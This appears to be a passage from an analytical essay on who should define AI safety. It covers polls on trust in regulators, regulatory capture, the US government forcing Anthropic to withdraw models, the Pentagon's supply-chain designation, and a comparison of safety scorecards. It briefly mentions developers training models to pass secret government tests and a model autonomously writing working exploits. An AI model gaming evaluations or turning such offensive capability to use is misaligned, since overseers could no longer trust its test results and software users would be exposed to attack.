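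The wording of the question may also affect the answers. Later in 2025, Pew asked people in 25 countries whether they trusted their own country to regulate the use of AI effectively. In the United States 44% did and 47% did not, a much more favorable result than in the first survey. Americans may think better of "the United States" than of "the government", though Pew also asked the questions at different times. In India 89% trusted their own country, compared with 22% in Greece.

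A 2025 Gallup survey for the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, came closer to measuring who Americans think should judge AI. It found that 72% wanted independent experts to run safety tests, a larger share than chose the government or the developers. R Street, a free-market think tank, cites another Pew poll in which 57% of Americans rated AI's risks to society as high and only 25% rated its benefits that way.

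None of these questions was about who should decide how much risk is acceptable, so a politician can't fairly cite the answers as a mandate for a particular regulator, and a company can't treat distrust of the government as support for self-regulation.

### How companies capture regulators

In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon drilling platform exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing eleven workers. As *Regulatory Capture* (2026) recounts, investigators found that the Minerals Management Service, which supervised offshore drilling, had accepted meals, gifts and sometimes illegal payments from the companies it regulated. It had also rubber-stamped inspection reports. The Obama administration abolished the agency and divided its work among three new ones.

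Companies can capture a regulator without bribing anyone. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines capture as industry influence that results in a policy against the public interest. Under this definition, lobbying that produces a good law is not capture, and neither is a bad law that officials wrote without industry influence.

Wei and colleagues interviewed AI policy experts from government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups in early 2024. They excluded anyone who worked at the time for a company developing general-purpose models. Experts named agenda-setting as an important source of industry influence in 15 of the 17 interviews, direct lobbying in 13 and influence over academics in 10.

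Companies can choose what everyone else argues about. One former congressional staffer said that companies prefer to fight "in the technical weeds", and compared it to debating military strategy with generals who produce all the statistics. An AI ethics researcher complained that companies treat diversity in generated text and images as the main test of ethical AI, which draws attention away from AI's effects on work and inequality. Companies can also withhold information. Interviewees mentioned how little OpenAI had disclosed about GPT-4 compared with its earlier models.

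Experts also worried that voluntary documents such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy would set the agenda for regulation. This has since happened with SB 53, which relies on such documents. Legislators may have copied the companies' idea because it was a good one, so this isn't necessarily regulatory capture.

Companies can use the prospect of a job to influence current officials, and can hire former officials for their knowledge. One expert predicted that whoever wrote the first AI rules would be "highly sought after". Two experts independently mentioned Cédric O, a former senior French official who co-founded Mistral and then, by their account, lobbied for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would have exempted the company. The experts disagreed about how much this "revolving door" mattered in American AI policy at the time.

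Funding can also have a subtler influence. Academics often need a company's money or computing power to study large models, so they may choose projects that the company finds useful. Companies sometimes pay for technical staff in government too. The former congressional staffer thought this extra expertise sometimes made offices less likely to propose the most extreme rules. That could be capture or better lawmaking, depending on whether those rules would have been good.

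Most of the 17 interviewees did not think companies had already captured American AI policy. Most feared that industry influence would produce weak rules or none, and only three discussed companies using regulation to hold back competitors. The sample is small, so these counts are a rough guide, and the interviews took place before California, New York or Illinois passed a frontier AI law. Later events, such as the removal of audits from SB 53, fit the fear of weak rules better than the fear of excessive ones.

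Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, are much more pessimistic. They analysed 100 news articles about four events between 2023 and 2025, and counted 249 instances of what they call capture mechanisms. The most common kinds were attempts to shape public debate, and violations or contentious interpretations of existing law. Their count is good evidence that companies seek influence in many ways, but we can't tell from it how often they succeeded. Several companies, for example, lobbied hard over the AI Act and lost.

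### Does capture strengthen the case for companies?

Metcalf argues in *AI safety and regulatory capture* (2025) that AI safety rules have "enormous potential" for capture, and that powerful organisations could use them to enrich themselves unjustly. Dickinson's *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) draws on Metcalf to argue against AI-specific laws. Large companies gain a lot from a favourable rule while everyone else loses a little, so the companies have more reason to fight over the details. Dickinson would rather let judges apply the general law on fraud, injury and contracts.

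Professional groups, like companies, might capture a regulator. Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that AI threatens the incomes of teachers, doctors, lawyers and other well-organised groups. An association of doctors might persuade a regulator that a medical chatbot is unsafe unless a doctor checks every answer. The association could be right about the danger, but its members would also profit from a rule requiring those checks.

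R Street adds that people with sincere motives can help those with selfish ones. It borrows a theory about Baptists and bootleggers, who both supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales, the Baptists on moral grounds and the bootleggers because the bans helped their business. R Street casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists. The comparison explains how an alliance could form, but it doesn't show that the advocates are wrong, since drinking can be harmful even if bootleggers profit from a ban.

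These are good reasons to distrust regulators, but they do little to justify letting developers define safety. Suppose a developer wants to count a jailbreak as serious only if it works on 90% of prohibited requests. It can make that change itself if it writes the test, but if a regulator writes the test, the developer has to persuade officials, perhaps at a hearing where critics can object. Dickinson's alternative also leaves the final decision to public officials rather than companies, because judges would make it. Judges are probably harder to lobby than a regulator, but they usually have to wait until someone has been harmed and can afford to sue.

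A regulator captured by the companies it oversees can be worse than none. It might refuse licences to new competitors, or give a dangerous product official approval that reassures customers and discourages lawsuits. Legislators should therefore be most careful with licences and protection from liability, which are valuable to a company that captures the regulator. A duty to report accidents is much harder to turn against a competitor.

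Wei and colleagues recommend more technical expertise in government and civil society, independent funding, stronger ethics and transparency rules, and better access for groups outside industry. Most of these measures would make officials less dependent on companies for knowledge and money. In *AI Policy for Whom?* (2025), Ericson, Carli and colleagues go further and argue for democratic control over technological infrastructure. That could reduce the companies' power, but it would give more power to governments, which have their own interests.

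### Two models withdrawn

A June 2026 executive order called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the US government access to leading AI models up to 30 days before their release. The order stated that it created no licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, days after the company released one of them, Fable 5, to the public. Anthropic could not restore them until 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

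The government cited national security, and it had reason to worry. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic's earlier Mythos system had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in virtually every major operating system and browser. It could also write working attacks without human guidance, for as little as $50 a run. Fable 5 was a successor with safeguards, and officials could reasonably have wanted to know how well they worked before foreign users had access.

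*Lawfare*'s *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) criticises the resulting arrangement. Once the government has shown that it can take a product off the market, a developer is unlikely to regard the review as voluntary. In early November, *The Information* reported that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework.

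Officials may have good reasons to keep some of the tests secret, since developers could train their models to pass them. But the government could publish which kinds of danger justify an order, who makes the decision, how long it lasts and how a company can appeal, all without revealing the tests. Until it does, outsiders will have trouble telling whether a company lost access to the market because its model is dangerous or because it annoyed the president. The secrecy also hurts officials who acted in good faith, because they can't easily prove that they did.

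### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic asked the Pentagon for assurances that it would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, limits that Anthropic considered a matter of safety. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that can shut a company out of defence work.

The government has a serious argument that elected leaders and the officers who answer to them should decide how a country fights, and that a supplier that can change its model's behavior might interfere with an operation. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk.

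In August, by contrast, a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. The two courts applied different laws, so their rulings don't strictly contradict each other, but a developer who wants to criticise the government can't be confident of protection. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the ruling against it still stood in mid-November.

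If the Pentagon had only wanted an AI supplier with no such conditions, it could have bought from another company. The designation went further. It would be easier to defend if officials had shown that Anthropic was likely to tamper with a model in use, not just that it could, since any supplier that updates its software has some ability to influence it.

The government's authority to define AI safety is weakest on surveillance, because the government itself creates the risk. Americans for Responsible Innovation objects to companies writing their own rules, and the same objection applies to a government that wants to decide, without outside review, how it may watch its citizens. Voters can't hold officials responsible for surveillance they don't know about, so judges and legislators need to set the limits and have enough access to classified information to enforce them.

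Anthropic's own limits are not an adequate substitute, because a company that can't see how a customer uses its model will struggle to enforce any definition of safe use. According to the Future of Life Institute, journalists asked Dario Amodei about the company's possible role in a military strike that reportedly killed around 120 children. Amodei did not know how the military had used the system, but said the use "doesn't even violate our red lines" because a human had made the final decision.

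### Two scorecards

Advocacy groups can embarrass a company with a bad grade, though they can't withdraw a model or ban a supplier. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from AI, publishes an AI Safety Index twice a year. Its July 2026 edition has 37 indicators in six domains, from the harm that products already cause to plans for controlling much more capable AI. Seven outside experts read the evidence and grade each company in the domains they know about, weighting the indicators within a domain however they like. The institute averages the reviewers' grades for each domain, then gives the six domains equal weight in the overall grade.

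SaferAI, a non-profit that specialises in risk management, looks only at companies' safety frameworks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) describe its method in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They scored twelve companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They weighted the criteria by their own view of each one's importance, then gave equal weight to four broad dimensions.

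The table compares the two sets of scores, along with the previous ones from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025). The index's maximum score is 4.3.

| Company | AI Safety Index, December 2025 | AI Safety Index, July 2026 | SaferAI, 2025 frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | 34% |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | 20% |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | 21% |
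| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | Not scored |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | Not scored |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | 16% |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | Not scored |
| Mistral | Not scored | 0.33 | Not scored |

SaferAI's figures come from before February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. The group updated its ratings in July.

Letter grades make small differences look bigger. OpenAI's score in the index fell by only 0.03, but that put it just below the cutoff for a C+. The institute's report gives OpenAI a C in one place and a C+ in another.

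The two groups also rank Google DeepMind and Meta differently. Stelling and colleagues put Meta slightly ahead because its framework contains firmer commitments, while Google DeepMind's relies more on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". The index puts Google DeepMind well ahead because it also considers research, testing and what companies disclose. Both rankings could be right, since they measure different things.

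### What happens if the weights change?

Anthropic beats OpenAI by one percentage point in SaferAI's ratings, and a small change in the weights would remove that lead.

| Dimension | Anthropic | OpenAI | SaferAI's weight | Alternative weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 26% | 32% | 25% | 30% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 21% | 28% | 25% | 25% |
| Risk treatment | 41% | 38% | 25% | 25% |
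| Risk governance | 49% | 35% | 25% | 20% |

With the alternative weights, the totals are:

Anthropic: 0.30 × 26 + 0.25 × 21 + 0.25 × 41 + 0.20 × 49 = 33.1

OpenAI: 0.30 × 32 + 0.25 × 28 + 0.25 × 38 + 0.20 × 35 = 33.1

Moving any more weight from governance to risk identification would put OpenAI first. Risk identification could deserve more weight because a company can't manage a danger it hasn't noticed, but governance could too, because commercial pressure can lead managers to ignore dangers they know about. A one-point lead is too small to justify choosing one company over the other.

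Larger gaps are more informative. Cohere, a Canadian company, finished last with 8%. Anthropic scored much higher in all four dimensions, so no set of weights could reverse their order.

Anthropic's lead in the AI Safety Index is also fairly secure. OpenAI beat it only on risk assessment, where both companies got a C+. Even if OpenAI's lead there were as large as their shared grade allows, it would come first overall only if risk assessment made up more than half of the total, instead of a sixth. Lower down, Z.ai is ahead of Alibaba Cloud by only 0.01. Counting governance twice would probably reverse their order, because Alibaba got a D- for it and Z.ai got an F.

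Outsiders can't run the same test on the weights inside each domain, because the institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential. SaferAI is easier to check because it published a score, quotations and reasons for each of its 780 combinations of company and criterion. A company can therefore identify the exact judgement it disputes.

Neither group can see much of what happens inside a company. Stelling and colleagues warn that a developer could score well for having a danger threshold even if the threshold is too high to be useful. A developer could also break its promises without losing marks. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the index's scores don't certify how safely individual models perform in use, so a hospital would be wrong to treat Anthropic's C+ as a safety rating for a medical product.

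### Who checks the scorers?

Mistral, which came last in the index, told Axios that the method penalises companies that let anyone download their models. Mistral argues that its customers can add the safety controls they need, and that letting a handful of companies decide "behind closed doors" what is safe for everyone is risky (Axios, *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026).

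The complaint is partly fair. One indicator covers whether a company stops customers from removing a model's safeguards by retraining it, and stopping them is very hard once they have downloaded the model. But Mistral also failed on governance and safety frameworks. It could publish a whistleblowing policy without changing how it releases models. Stelling and colleagues also list it among the companies that promised in 2024 to publish a safety framework and then didn't, and it didn't answer the institute's survey.

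*New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports newer evidence against Mistral's position. The tracker examines how models behave as autonomous agents, and downloadable models did worst. Customers may be able to correct that behaviour, but only if they know about it and have the skill. Mistral's point about concentrated power still stands, because it concerns who decides, not how well a model behaves.

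The institute has interests of its own. Two of the indicators reward companies for answering its survey and for endorsing an October 2025 statement it organised, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A company can oppose such a ban and still be careful. But these two indicators make little difference to the ranking. If reviewers gave all ten indicators in that domain equal weight, removing both would raise Mistral's overall score by about 0.04 at most, and Mistral would still come last.

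The choice of reviewers probably matters more. Axios notes that several of them share strong concerns about advanced AI. One, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, which sponsored SB 53, and the index grades companies on how they engage with AI safety laws. The institute says it chose reviewers without conflicts of interest, and it doesn't reveal who graded which domain. It could answer this criticism by adding a few reviewers who are more optimistic about AI and publishing each reviewer's grades.

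The Future of Life Institute also campaigns for the laws it wants. The news items on its page *AI company safety practices fall short of public commitments* include the launch, in early 2026, of a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation. Much of the institute's money came from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, who in 2021 gave it cryptocurrency then worth about $665 million. A rich donor makes a group less dependent on AI companies, but also on ordinary members who might object to its views. SaferAI discloses a more direct conflict of interest. It helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third in SaferAI's ratings.

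Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at the companies, and that more than half of them had taken part. That is a reasonable defence of publishing grades. Companies can ignore the index, journalists can criticise it, and rival groups can publish their own, so the institute needs no public mandate. It would need one if a government refused contracts to any company graded below C, because officials would then be handing a public decision to seven unelected people whose individual grades nobody can inspect.

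Researchers have started to score governments as well. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) compares seven countries and the European Union, and requires every score to refer to a specific provision in an official document. Like SaferAI's method, it doesn't measure enforcement, so a government could earn a good score for a reporting duty that its officials never enforce.
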